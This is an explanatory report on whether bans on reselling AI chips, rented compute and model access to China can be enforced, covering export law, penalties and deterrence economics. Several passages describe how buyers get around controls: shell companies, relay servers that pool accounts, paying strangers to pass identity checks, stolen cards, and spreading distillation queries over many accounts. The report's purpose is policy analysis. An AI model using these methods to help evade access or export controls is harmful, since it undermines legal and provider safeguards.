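# Can bans on reselling AI computing power and model access be enforced?

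## What is traded, and what enforcing a ban means

AI compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. A firm that wants to work with advanced AI can buy the chips, rent time on chips in somebody else's data centre, or pay a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI to use a finished model. The US government requires a licence for sales of advanced chips to China. The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI officially supports users in mainland China. Brokers, shell companies, cloud firms and operators of forwarding servers have developed a resale trade to get around both kinds of ban.

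### Three goods and how they reach a buyer

A chip is a physical object that has to be shipped to its user. Nvidia sells few of its data-centre chips directly to the firms that use them, Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. According to Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Nvidia usually sells chips to a partner such as Supermicro, which builds them into servers, typically eight to a machine. The servers then go to an AI laboratory or a cloud provider, sometimes through several layers of distributors and resellers. The laboratory or cloud provider is the end user, meaning the person or firm that finally uses the good. An intermediary is anyone between the authorised seller and the end user.

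Illicit trade usually starts with an intermediary. Grunewald and Fist describe a case that the news site The Information reconstructed from procurement documents and interviews with smugglers. A company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth $120 million. A Malaysian broker helped it set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website and email address, and rented space in a Malaysian data centre so that any visiting Nvidia staff would find the chips at the location given in the paperwork. Some weeks later the chips left for China. This last step is called diversion, which means moving a lawfully sold chip to a destination or user that the authorisation does not cover. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) divides smuggling into two steps, taking the chip out of the legitimate supply chain and then passing it to a user in China. When the buyer runs its own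 shell company, as in this case, Epoch counts the transfer from the shell to the buyer as the resale.

Rented computing power is a service. A cloud provider buys chips, installs them in a data centre and lets customers run programs on them over a network, which is known as remote access. Only data crosses the border, so Chinese companies can lease cloud capacity in Malaysia to use chips that nobody may ship to them, as The Economist reported in *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*. Much of this is legal. According to Epoch, US rules generally permit Chinese customers to use chips abroad, subject to limits on the purpose and checks against sanctions lists. Access is unauthorised when a customer passes capacity on to a sanctioned firm, or when a local subsidiary signs a contract that its parent could not sign.

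The term "end user" is ambiguous here. For the chip's exporter, it means the cloud provider. Anyone who wants to know who is training a model has to look at least one step further, to the provider's customer, and perhaps several steps further if that customer resells access.

A customer who buys model access uses a model that stays on its developer's servers. The customer opens an account and either types into a website or connects a program through an API, which carries the program's requests to the model and returns the answers. A secret key identifies the account a request belongs to. The provider measures use in tokens, which are units of text, and charges per token or a flat monthly fee. Model access also has lawful intermediaries. OpenRouter offers developers many models through one connection under agreements with the providers, and software firms build models into their own products.

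An account or key works for whoever holds it, so reselling access requires no shipping. Resold access usually runs through a relay, a server that forwards customers' requests to a model under accounts that the relay's operator controls. In China, people call it a "transfer station". Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* traces the chain for Anthropic's Claude models. Account merchants buy accounts in bulk or register them with foreign phone numbers from text-message services. The relay operator pools these accounts and takes payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. Customers, some of whom are resellers themselves, only need to change the address to which their software sends requests. The provider sees only the relay, which hides the users' identities and locations (Help Net Security, *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region*, 2026).

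The goods also differ in what a seller can do after the sale. Nvidia has practically no control over a server once it has reached Shenzhen, though the buyer would find it expensive to replace. A cloud firm or model provider can cut off a customer at once, but the customer may return the same day under another name.

### Control points

A control point is a stage in the trade where someone can observe, refuse or stop a transaction. The chip chain has many: Nvidia's sale to the server maker, each later resale, customs, and inspection of the data centre where the chips are supposed to be. US regulations require exporters to trace end users down this chain, but C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) finds that enforcement gaps remain and calls for stricter, consistent verification by intermediaries. According to Grunewald and Fist, one reason the gaps persist is that the government relies largely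 on exporters to screen buyers. Exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, so they have an incentive to do the minimum checks required and learn little beyond that.

For rented computing power, the cloud firm is the obvious place to enforce a ban, since it signs the contract and runs the machines. The US government took the same view in May 2025. Its guidance, summarised in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, said suppliers should treat it as a warning sign if a cloud provider trains models for firms with headquarters in China.

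Model providers can act against resale at registration, at payment and by monitoring traffic. The main tool at registration is the "know your customer" check, in which a seller verifies who the customer is and, for a company, who owns it. Qian writes that Anthropic asks for a phone number, an overseas credit card and a matching billing address, and since April 2026 it has also asked selected users for a government photo ID and a live selfie.

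### Who forbids the trade, and why

States act mainly for security reasons, using export controls, which require a licence to send certain goods or technology to certain countries or users. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls. It has controlled advanced AI chips since October 2022 to slow China's progress in advanced AI and, above all, to keep the chips out of military and intelligence projects.

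The government has also restricted models directly, ordering Anthropic on June 12, 2026 to withhold Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The Commerce Secretary's letter required a licence for any transfer to a foreign person "wherever located" and gave no reason, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way around the model's safeguards. The government lifted the order on June 30.

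Model companies also set their own prohibitions. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused service to any entity more than half owned by companies from unsupported regions such as China, wherever that entity operates. One motive for such limits is security, which was a concern before the June order. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* that Anthropic first released Mythos only to selected partners because the model is so good at exploiting software vulnerabilities. Another motive is commercial. A competitor can use a strong model's answers to train a cheaper one, a technique called distillation, and so acquire part of its ability at a fraction of the development cost. Fraud is a third concern. In *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, Lenhard (2026) says acquaintances told him of companies that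 lose millions of dollars a day to abuse of accounts and free credits, though this is hearsay and he names none of the companies.

China also restricts relays, but for different reasons. Its rules require providers to register AI services and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public, and foreign models offered through relays have not met either requirement. In June 2026 China's Ministry of State Security issued a public warning, 国家安全部's *AI中转站”，风险要防范* (2026), about relays that send users' data abroad without the required assessment, resell that data, or pass off weak models as strong ones. The ministry defined relays as a layer between users and model companies, including Chinese ones, and advised people to choose properly authorised platforms, but it did not object to relays as such.

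Qian judged in May 2026 that Beijing had little interest in cutting its developers off from American models. That judgement needs some revision, because by August 田's commentary in a Singapore newspaper, *清查AI中转站*, had described inspections aimed at relays for foreign models. Selling export-controlled chips, by contrast, is not illegal inside China, according to Epoch, so a dealer there breaks an American rule but no Chinese one.

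### Four meanings of "enforced"

People who say that a ban works, or that it has failed, often have different results in mind. Four of them need separate names.

1. *Quantity*: fewer chips, hours of computing or tokens reach barred buyers than would reach them without the ban.
2. *Price and quality*: barred buyers pay more, wait longer or get worse goods.
3. *Identification*: the seller can tell who the end user is.
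4. *Punishment*: violators lose money, goods, accounts or their liberty.

Most bans aim to reduce quantity, which is the hardest of the four to observe. Estimating a ban's effect on it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the ban, and guessing the detection rate, which is the share of violations that investigators, companies or journalists discover.

Prices are easier to see, but they can mislead about how well a ban works. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks, which suggests a weak ban. Relay customers in China often pay about a tenth of the official price for Claude, so the ban seems to have lowered the price they pay, but they can't be sure of getting what they paid for. An operator can sell access to one model and answer with another, usually a cheaper one, which is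 called model substitution. Some buyers get nothing. Cheng, in *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*, interviewed a researcher who paid a reseller 1,250 yuan (about $190) for an account that he never managed to open.

A customer can pass an identity check without being the person who will use the model. Cheng also spoke to Indonesians who register accounts and pass the checks for a dollar or two. The document and the face are genuine, but they belong to someone other than the user. Chip sellers face the same deception on a larger scale. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) reports that prosecutors in Singapore accused three men of misleading server suppliers about who would end up using the machines.

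Punishment tends to fall on intermediaries, sometimes for breaking a different rule from the one the model company cares about. The operator of a Shanghai relay wrote that police had held him for 37 days for obtaining model access by illegal means. *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026), a report in the magazine 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek), adds that at least one other operator then hurriedly closed down.

An account ban can achieve some of these results without the others. Suppose Anthropic spots an account in a relay's pool and closes it. The company has punished a violation and made a partial identification, since it recognised the account as false but doesn't know who was using it. The quantity of use hardly changes, because suppliers can set up a replacement "within hours", according to Qian, and in the meantime the relay can send its customers' requests through other accounts in the pool. The effect on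 price depends on the buyer. Bans did cost one Chinese entrepreneur money. He told Cheng that he had lost nearly 20 Claude accounts and for a while bought a new one each time. More recently he has considered spending the money on Google's Gemini instead.

Chip smugglers can change routes in a similar way. The Wire China describes a buyer named Hsu who told the server maker Lenovo that his chips were for an AI company in Thailand. After BIS agents detained the shipment in Atlanta, Hsu turned to a network of warehouses around New York, where, investigators allege, workers relabelled the chips under a fake company name.

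A company can also stop all prohibited use of its own service without identifying any prohibited users. When the order of June 2026 arrived, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it could not reliably tell foreign nationals from other users in real time, as Paganini (2026) explains in *Washington Pulled the Plug on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models*. Every customer who was allowed to use the models lost access too.

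### When a leak matters

Whether a ban that some buyers evade is worth having depends on what it is meant to prevent. If the worry is bulk use, such as training large models or equipping an army's data centres, a ban that stops only some of the chips still helps. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2025, but only about 3 percent of the world's. A government that wants China's total to stay well below that of the United States and its allies could accept that much smuggling, but one that wants China's own stock to be small could not. Chinese developers do seem to feel the shortage despite the smuggling. The founder of the AI company DeepSeek said in September 2024 that the company's problem was bans on shipments of advanced chips, and had never been money.

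A check that blocks most attempts to get access can still fail to stop a single dangerous user. If a check stops 95 percent of attempts, and each attempt is independent, then 5,000 of 100,000 attempts by ordinary users succeed. But one determined person who tries 20 times gets in with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Real attempts are not independent, since both the provider and the intruder may learn from each failure, but the gap between the two figures is large enough to remain after substantial correction. This is Qian's worry about relays. The methods a programmer in China uses to get around a regional block would plausibly also work for a terrorist who wants a model's help with a biological weapon. A model that can break into computer systems raises the same problem.

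Distillation lies somewhere in between. It takes many queries, so limits on volume can hinder it, but the operator can spread those queries across many accounts. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that one proxy network had managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. Chips are mostly a bulk problem, because one smuggled server does little for a laboratory that needs thousands. Model access is both a bulk problem and a single-user problem, and making tokens scarcer or more expensive helps very little with the second if the provider still cannot tell who is sending the queries.

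## What laws and contracts forbid

The ban on reselling chips comes from US export law, which applies to the chip itself and so binds anyone who handles it, including a dealer who has never done business with Nvidia. The ban on reselling model access comes from the developer's terms of service, a contract that binds only the customer who accepted it. A programmer who uses a model through a relay has usually made no agreement with the developer.

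### Which chip sales need a licence

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which give an item a new user or a new use within a single foreign country. A dealer in Shenzhen who sells a smuggled server to a firm across town therefore commits a new violation of US law. BIS sometimes acts on such transfers. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026) mentions a $1.5 million settlement in January 2026 with a European company whose Chinese subsidiary had passed chipmaking items to a factory on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that nobody may supply with controlled goods without a licence.

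Under the foreign direct product rule, US law can also control chips made abroad if their makers used American technology. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that such a chip stays under control after someone builds it into a foreign server, so assembling the server in Taiwan or Malaysia does not exempt the chip.

BIS presumes that it will refuse licences to export the most advanced chips to China. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made an exception for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips, and the agency now reviews applications for these case by case. The exporter must certify that its shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships to users in the United States and will not delay American orders. It must also certify that an independent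 American laboratory tests the chips, or a sample of each batch, before export, and that the Chinese buyer screens any customers who will use the chips remotely. The exporter must name those customers if they or their parent companies are based in one of seven countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

The exception covers only direct exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. The presumption of denial still applies to an H200 that reaches China through a Singapore broker and, under the January rule, to one bound for a Chinese company's data centre in a third country. Violations are harder to detect now that some H200s can reach China legally. An H200 in a Chinese server room no longer proves that anyone broke the law, so an investigator needs the paperwork as well as the chip. Morrison Foerster also reports a 25 percent tariff on chips that enter the United States on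 their way to certain foreign buyers, which raises the price of the lawful route. Grunewald and Fist found earlier that smuggled chips cost little more than the American price. If that is still true, licensed chips may now be more expensive than smuggled ones.

A second rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a risk of diversion there. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for buyers the government has approved in advance. In the other five countries, companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the seller reports every month who bought what, how much they bought, and who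 ultimately owns the buyer. The rule also covers data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese-owned customers. BIS used to regard this service as outside the export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The new licence requirement changes what investigators have to prove. Previously, if a supplier sold chips to a Malaysian company, investigators had to show that the chips were meant for China or a Chinese-owned firm. Now the sale is a violation if the supplier had no licence and the buyer was not exempt, whatever happens to the chips later. A smuggler's shell company can still lie in a licence application, but it has to convince licensing officers as well as the supplier.

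One way around export controls is to buy the chips inside the United States. In CyberScoop's *We’re only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026), Jack Burnham, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, complains that the law is designed to stop chips from leaving the country but does not block Chinese firms from buying them there. He wants Congress to require closer scrutiny of customers before the chips reach customs. A domestic sale needs no export licence, but a buyer who plans to smuggle the chips out is already breaking the law when he orders them, though the government would have to prove the plan.

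### What counts as a violation

That offence comes from a list in BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, which is broad enough to reach every intermediary in the chip trade. The main entries are these:

| Forbidden act | Whom it can reach | What BIS must show in a civil case |
|---|---|---|
| Exporting, re-exporting or transferring a chip without a required licence | Manufacturer, distributor, broker or any later owner | The movement and the missing licence |
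| Causing or aiding a violation | A broker who sets up the shell company | A violation and the person's part in it |
| Buying, storing, selling, transporting, financing or servicing a chip connected with a violation | Warehouse, freight firm, bank or repair shop | Knowledge of a past, imminent or intended violation |
| Giving false information or hiding a material fact | Anyone who supplies the paperwork, directly or through somebody else | A false or misleading statement, or a concealed fact |
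| Acting to evade the rules | Anyone in the chain | Intent to evade |

The first entry does not mention knowledge, so an exporter can violate it by honest mistake. Under the entry on false information, BIS treats a statement about a shipment as continuing in effect, so a buyer who truthfully names a Thai end user and later finds a Chinese one has to notify the agency of the change.

Under the regulations, a distributor who learns that a customer has diverted servers "may notify" BIS but has no general duty to do so. The distributor must not, however, continue to service those machines.

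### What a seller has to know

Some offences require knowledge, and some licence requirements apply only when a seller knows that an item will go to a forbidden user or serve a forbidden purpose. The regulations define knowledge broadly, to include both positive knowledge and "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will arise. Investigators can infer that awareness when someone consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. This definition has been in the export rules since 1996, and the same concept appears in American anti-bribery law, where prosecutors use it against companies that pay bribes through agents, according to NYU.

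For a long time BIS made little use of the wider definition. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025), a legal commentary, sees a change in BIS's July 2025 settlement with Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software. Cadence had sold to Central South CAD Center, which BIS said was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, an organisation on the Entity List. BIS argued that Cadence had "reason to know" who the customer was. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) adds that some exports to an associated entity took place after Cadence's own lawyers had spotted the connection and worked to drop the customer.

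A company with a legal department keeps written records of such things, but a supplier that asks few questions leaves investigators much less evidence. The definition of knowledge covers deliberate ignorance, but someone still has to show that it was deliberate.

BIS tries to narrow that gap with lists of "red flags", the circumstances that should make a seller stop and ask. BIS tells firms to decide whether any are present before they proceed, although its guidance expressly does not change the regulations. Missing a red flag is therefore not a separate offence. Its importance is as evidence, since a seller who went ahead in spite of several warning signs will find it hard to deny an awareness of a high probability. BIS has also published a list specific to advanced chips, based on diversion schemes that it had uncovered. Among the signs that Morrison Foerster draws from the guidance and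 from recent cases are these:

- The buyer has no history in the business and no equipment that could use the chips.
- The data centre lacks the power, cooling or floor space for the order.
- A freight company appears in the papers as the final user.
- The money comes from a firm that receives none of the goods.

The November rule adds another, which applies when a data centre's operator cannot or will not give enough information about its customers. The exporter has to resolve that doubt before shipping.

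These checks are limited to what a seller can see. The buyer of the 2,400 H100 chips described earlier designed his Malaysian shell company to look ordinary. A supplier who visited and found everything in place might honestly lack the knowledge that the definition requires.

### Penalties for export violations

BIS can impose civil penalties itself after offering the accused a hearing. The U.S. Code's *Penalties* sets the maximum for each violation at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The government generally raises the $300,000 figure each year for inflation, according to the University of Rochester's *Violations / Penalties*. BIS can also revoke a licence or bar someone from exporting at all.

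The Justice Department brings criminal cases and has to prove that the defendant acted wilfully, which roughly means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. The maximum fine is $1 million, and an individual can also go to prison for up to 20 years. A convicted smuggler forfeits the goods, anything used to commit the crime and the gross proceeds. BIS can then deny the smuggler export privileges for up to ten years and extend that bar to people and companies with a proven connection to the smuggler, such as ownership.

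If those 2,400 chips were sold in a single $120 million transaction, the maximum civil penalty would be $240 million, while the criminal fine would be less than one percent of the sale. Most of the financial threat therefore comes from the civil penalty and forfeiture. A shell company with no money has little to lose from either, so the main risk for the people behind it is prison, if they ever come within reach of an American court.

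Established companies have received the largest recent penalties. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking machines, and a Korean affiliate agreed to pay about $252 million. They had moved assembly and testing to South Korea and shipped machines from there without licences. According to BIS, compliance staff had applied the wrong legal test to decide whether the machines were still American. The penalty was twice the value of the transactions, the legal maximum. Cadence pleaded guilty and paid $140 million in penalties and forfeitures. The German engineering company Bosch paid about $36 million in June 2026 over sensors and software for Huawei. The Justice Department declined to prosecute Bosch because it had reported itself and cooperated.

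Those three cases show that BIS can penalize a large firm heavily, even for a violation attributed to poor legal analysis or an overstretched compliance team, though none of them involved smuggled AI chips. BIS also treats self-disclosure as a reason for leniency and deliberately hiding a significant violation as a reason for severity. That gives Bosch or Applied Materials good reason to come forward, but gives hardly any to a broker who can dissolve his company and open another.

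BIS can issue a denial order, a sanction that works without an arrest or a payment. The order forbids the person named in it to take part in trade in controlled American items, and it can forbid others to supply that person. It would badly hurt a foreign cloud company that needs new chips every year, but it would have no practical effect on a shell company set up for one purchase.

### What model providers forbid

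Model access has no comparable code of offences. The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, controlled certain model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule removed the control. In any case, a relay customer receives only the model's answers, not its weights. Since the government lifted its June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the ban on reselling model access has rested mainly on the providers' own terms.

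Anthropic's ownership rule is the most far-reaching of these. As Qian describes it, the rule counts direct and indirect ownership by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, and it closed a gap that had let foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms keep their API access. A Singapore company wholly owned by a Chinese parent loses access, while one that is 40 percent owned by Chinese companies falls below the threshold. The rule doesn't cover the personal accounts in a relay's pool, because private individuals, not companies, registered them.

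The US government published a similar rule in September 2025 but suspended it from November 10, during trade talks with Beijing. BIS's Affiliates Rule extended the Entity List to any firm in which listed organisations own 50 percent or more. While the rule is suspended, a listed company can generally escape the restrictions by trading through a subsidiary that BIS has not named. Lowenstein Sandler's *BIS Rule Requiring Expanded Diligence Further Postponed Until January 2027* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs until January 10, 2027, in step with the extended trade truce. The delay matters less for advanced chips than for other goods, because the chip rules already restrict sales to companies with a Chinese parent wherever they operate. But it illustrates that a government may give up enforcement in exchange for something else it wants.

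Developers authorise some resale. A cloud marketplace or a routing service such as OpenRouter forwards requests much as an unauthorised relay does, and a customer may see no technical difference. But the authorised service has an agreement with the model's developer, which the relay lacks. Under that agreement, the developer knows who the reseller is, can require it to screen customers, and can hold it responsible if it does not. Qian notes that lawful services charge standard rates. A price far below the official one is therefore a reasonable warning sign, but not proof, because lawful resellers may also offer discounts.

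### Why providers close accounts instead of suing

If a provider's terms let it refuse service to users from unsupported regions, it can close an account on strong suspicion, without first proving anything in court. Closing the account ends its use immediately.

Privity of contract would be an obstacle to a lawsuit, because under this rule a contract generally creates rights and duties only between the parties to it. An Indonesian might register an account for a dollar or two and sell it to a merchant, who passes it to a relay operator, who sells access to a programmer in Hangzhou. The Indonesian accepted Anthropic's terms, but the programmer's only agreement is with the relay. For breach of contract, Anthropic could therefore most easily sue the Indonesian, who earned the least from the sale and has the least money to pay damages.

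The relay operator is a better target, but Anthropic would have to identify the operator, persuade a court with jurisdiction to act, and prove a loss. Anthropic refuses to sell to users in China, so it can't easily claim that a relay took those customers away. It could claim the cost of the computing they used. That cost may be considerable when an operator divides one $200 monthly subscription among many heavy users, but it would rarely justify a case abroad against a business that can quickly disappear. Suing makes more sense against a large reseller with offices and assets in a country whose courts will enforce a judgment.

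### When a breach becomes a crime

Some relays use accounts obtained through conduct that would be criminal regardless of the terms of service. Qian describes merchants buying accounts with stolen credit cards, which lets relay operators get them for almost nothing. Paying with a stolen card is fraud or theft almost everywhere, and the cardholder and the bank can complain to their own police without waiting for the model company. Forged identity documents are another likely offence.

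Other tactics break a contract but perhaps no law. A customer who sells the unused part of a subscription has deceived nobody about who opened the account. It is harder to classify a merchant who registers many accounts under invented names to collect Anthropic's $5 credit for new users. He obtains something of value by deception, which is the core of fraud, but each credit is so small that a prosecutor would have to treat the whole operation as one scheme for the case to be worth bringing.

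Computer-misuse laws are hard to apply to relays because they typically punish people who enter a system without permission, while a relay logs in with a working key. A prosecutor would have to argue that permission does not count if someone obtained it by deception or passed it on against the provider's terms, and courts in different countries may disagree about that. Whether criminal law could reach a large part of the trade therefore depends largely on how the accounts were obtained. Qian found it difficult to verify what share comes from stolen cards.

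### The law in China

Chinese law, by contrast, does not forbid the sale of export-controlled American chips, but it does forbid relays from operating without registration. A chip dealer in China therefore has little to fear from the Chinese authorities unless he breaks another rule, for instance by evading import duties. US law forbids him to sell a chip that he knows was exported illegally, but he can ignore that law as long as he stays out of reach of American courts and does not need American suppliers.

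Relay operators face more legal risk, at least formally. Qian compares them to people who sell VPN services or Claude accounts on the shopping site Taobao, which the rules also forbid but which happens openly. Many small businesses skip registration and nothing happens to them. The risk grows with the size of the business, which gives operators a reason to stay small. Anthropic's terms are not Chinese law, but the authorities can close a relay for failing to register, whether or not the model's developer objects to the resale.

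### Reach and resources

BIS has considerable powers inside the United States. Under the 2018 act, its agents can search and seize goods, make arrests, and set up companies for undercover work, so an investigator could pose as a chip broker. They can also check after delivery that an item is at the location listed in its paperwork. Abroad, they may investigate only in ways "consistent with applicable law", and in practice they often need the host government's help. The November rule gives BIS some leverage to get that help, because when it considers a licence for Malaysia or Thailand, it weighs how well the country's export controls work and how closely its authorities cooperate with American investigators. China has no comparable incentive to help enforce a ban aimed at it.

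Export-control enforcement has been short of money. Burnham puts federal spending on it at $122 million in 2025 and compares this with a single smuggling case that involved about $2.5 billion in chips. The comparison proves little by itself, because an agency does not need to spend as much as smugglers turn over. Enforcement depends on how many licence applications, shipments and data centres the agency's staff can check, and how likely they are to find violations.

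BIS's funding is growing quickly. Miller & Chevalier report that the bureau received an extra $44 million for the 2026 fiscal year and began hiring agents and overseas officers. Morrison Foerster puts the year's budget increase at 23 percent. If both figures refer to the same increase, the bureau's total budget rose from roughly $190 million to $235 million. For 2027 the bureau has asked for a further $215 million, which would more than double its enforcement team and add specialised engineers.

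Miller & Chevalier describe high staff turnover, a long government shutdown and slower processing of licence applications in the period up to June 2026. BIS's workload has also grown since then, because the November rule added six countries whose chip orders may need a licence. BIS must also enforce a rule that, according to its own announcement, was written by the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule at all.

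## What economic theory predicts

An enforcement agency with a limited budget has to choose between catching more smugglers and punishing the few it catches more harshly. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) treated this choice as an economic problem. He assumed that people break a law when they expect to gain more from doing so, after allowing for the risk of punishment, than from spending the same time and money on something else. On this assumption, a smuggler may have the same motives as a lawful dealer but face different costs and benefits.

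### When smuggling stops paying

Suppose a smuggler buys goods for C and can resell them for R. With probability p, the authorities catch him, seize the goods and fine him F. If he gets through, he earns R − C. If they catch him, he loses C + F. His expected profit is therefore

(1 − p)(R − C) − p(C + F) = R − C − p(R + F),

which falls to zero when p = (R − C)/(R + F). Above that detection rate, smuggling loses money on average.

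In one reported chip deal, goods that cost about $50 million resold for $103 million. Without a fine, a reseller would expect to lose money on such a deal if the chance of confiscation exceeded 53/103, or 51 percent. A hypothetical $50 million fine would lower that threshold to 53/153, or 35 percent. The thresholds are the same whether agents confiscate the chips before the sale or the proceeds after it.

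The maximum civil penalty under US export law, twice the value of the transaction, would be $206 million here and would lower the threshold to 17 percent. But a shell company with no assets can't pay the penalty (lawyers call such an offender "judgment proof"), so its threshold stays at 51 percent.

The formula also shows why raising the detection rate tends to deter smugglers more than raising the fine. Enforcement costs the smuggler p(R + F) on average. If p is 10 percent and the fine is $50 million, doubling the detection rate adds $15.3 million to that cost, while doubling the fine adds only $5 million. Detection has the larger effect because it increases the chance of losing the goods as well as the chance of paying the fine.

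All this assumes that the smuggler knows p, cares only about average profit, has no other profitable use for his $50 million and spends nothing on concealment. If he spends $10 million on shell companies and false paperwork (again an invented figure), the threshold with the fine drops from 35 to 28 percent. The spending may still be worthwhile, because good paperwork also lowers his chance of getting caught.

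Becker converts a prison term into a sum of money by adding the earnings a prisoner loses to the value he places on his lost freedom and consumption. Suppose a prison term is as bad for a smuggler as losing $20 million. For the owner of the chips in the example, the threat of prison without a fine lowers the detection rate needed to deter him from 51 to 43 percent. For a freight agent who would earn $1 million from the deal, the rate is 1/21, or about 5 percent. Prison therefore deters hired helpers far more than owners, provided that a court can reach them. A dealer in Shenzhen may run a high risk of losing a shipment and almost no risk of an American prison, so a single detection rate can't describe both risks.

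Attitudes to risk matter too. A 10 percent chance of losing $20 million and a 20 percent chance of losing $10 million both cost $2 million on average. Someone who dislikes risk will fear the first more, so increasing the punishment deters them more than increasing the chance of conviction by the same proportion. The opposite is true for someone who enjoys risk. Becker noted that judges generally think certainty of punishment matters more than severity, and that if they are right, offenders must on balance like risk. He cited studies of seven serious crimes in American states, including burglary and car theft, that also suggested certainty matters more. This is weak evidence about how chip brokers would respond, because they have capital and lawyers.

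A government can save money by hiring fewer investigators and increasing the penalties to compensate. Becker thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined severe punishments with a low chance of capture.

The threshold also helps estimate how much risk smugglers think they run. If they keep trading and do not enjoy risk for its own sake, they must believe the detection rate is below the threshold. Suppose chips that cost $50 million sell for $55 million on the black market. Smugglers must then believe the rate is below 9 percent if they expect no fine, and below 5 percent if they expect a $50 million fine. Grunewald and Fist's finding that smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones therefore suggests that smugglers felt fairly safe at the time. The $103 million deal is consistent with a much higher risk but does not prove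 one, because a seller with few competitors can charge far above cost.

### How buyers respond to a higher price

So far the resale price has been fixed, but in a real market it rises with enforcement. Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, worked out how far. They used illegal drugs as their example and assumed that competition drives the price down to the average cost of delivering a unit, including the units that the authorities seize. If A is the money spent on avoiding detection, that cost is

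(C + A + pF)/(1 − p).

With C and F both at $50 million and A at zero, the price is $61 million at a detection rate of 10 percent and $93 million at 30 percent. The trade continues as long as enough buyers will pay the higher price. At the higher rate, smugglers who get through earn $43 million instead of $11 million, which makes up for the more frequent losses. Becker and colleagues likewise find that harsher punishment leaves expected profits unchanged but increases the earnings of smugglers who avoid detection.

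In this model, enforcement reduces the quantity sold only by raising the price, so its effect depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by one percent. The table shows the effect of doubling the price, assuming the elasticity is the same at every price.

| Elasticity | Quantity bought | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Falls by 29 percent | Rises by 41 percent |
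| −1 | Falls by 50 percent | Stays the same |
| −1.5 | Falls by 65 percent | Falls by 29 percent |

Becker and colleagues took −0.5 as a typical estimate of the price elasticity of demand for drugs, but warned that the data are poor and the estimates vary widely. There is no good reason to use that number for chips or tokens. A laboratory halfway through training a large model may pay almost anything for the servers it lacks. A programmer who finds Claude too expensive can switch to Gemini or a Chinese model, as the entrepreneur who lost nearly 20 accounts considered doing, so demand for any single model is probably quite elastic.

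The answer also depends on whether one measures purchases of smuggled chips or total use of computing power. If Chinese companies respond to a higher price for smuggled chips by renting the same kind of chip in Malaysia, demand for smuggled chips is elastic, but the companies' total use of computing power may hardly fall.

When demand is inelastic, meaning that the quantity bought falls by a smaller percentage than the price rises, a ban can reduce the quantity traded while increasing the total amount spent. The extra money pays for front companies, bribes and lost shipments. A rise in the dollar value of smuggling is therefore not enough to show that a ban is failing, without evidence that the number of chips smuggled also rose.

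Becker and colleagues also concluded that, with a demand elasticity of −0.5, enforcing a ban on drugs is worthwhile only if the harm drugs do to others is more than twice their value to users. This is true even if enforcement costs the government nothing, because suppliers' total costs rise as consumption falls. The argument applies only partly to AI chips, because Becker and colleagues count suppliers' costs as a loss to society, while the US government may not mind if Chinese buyers and their smugglers waste money.

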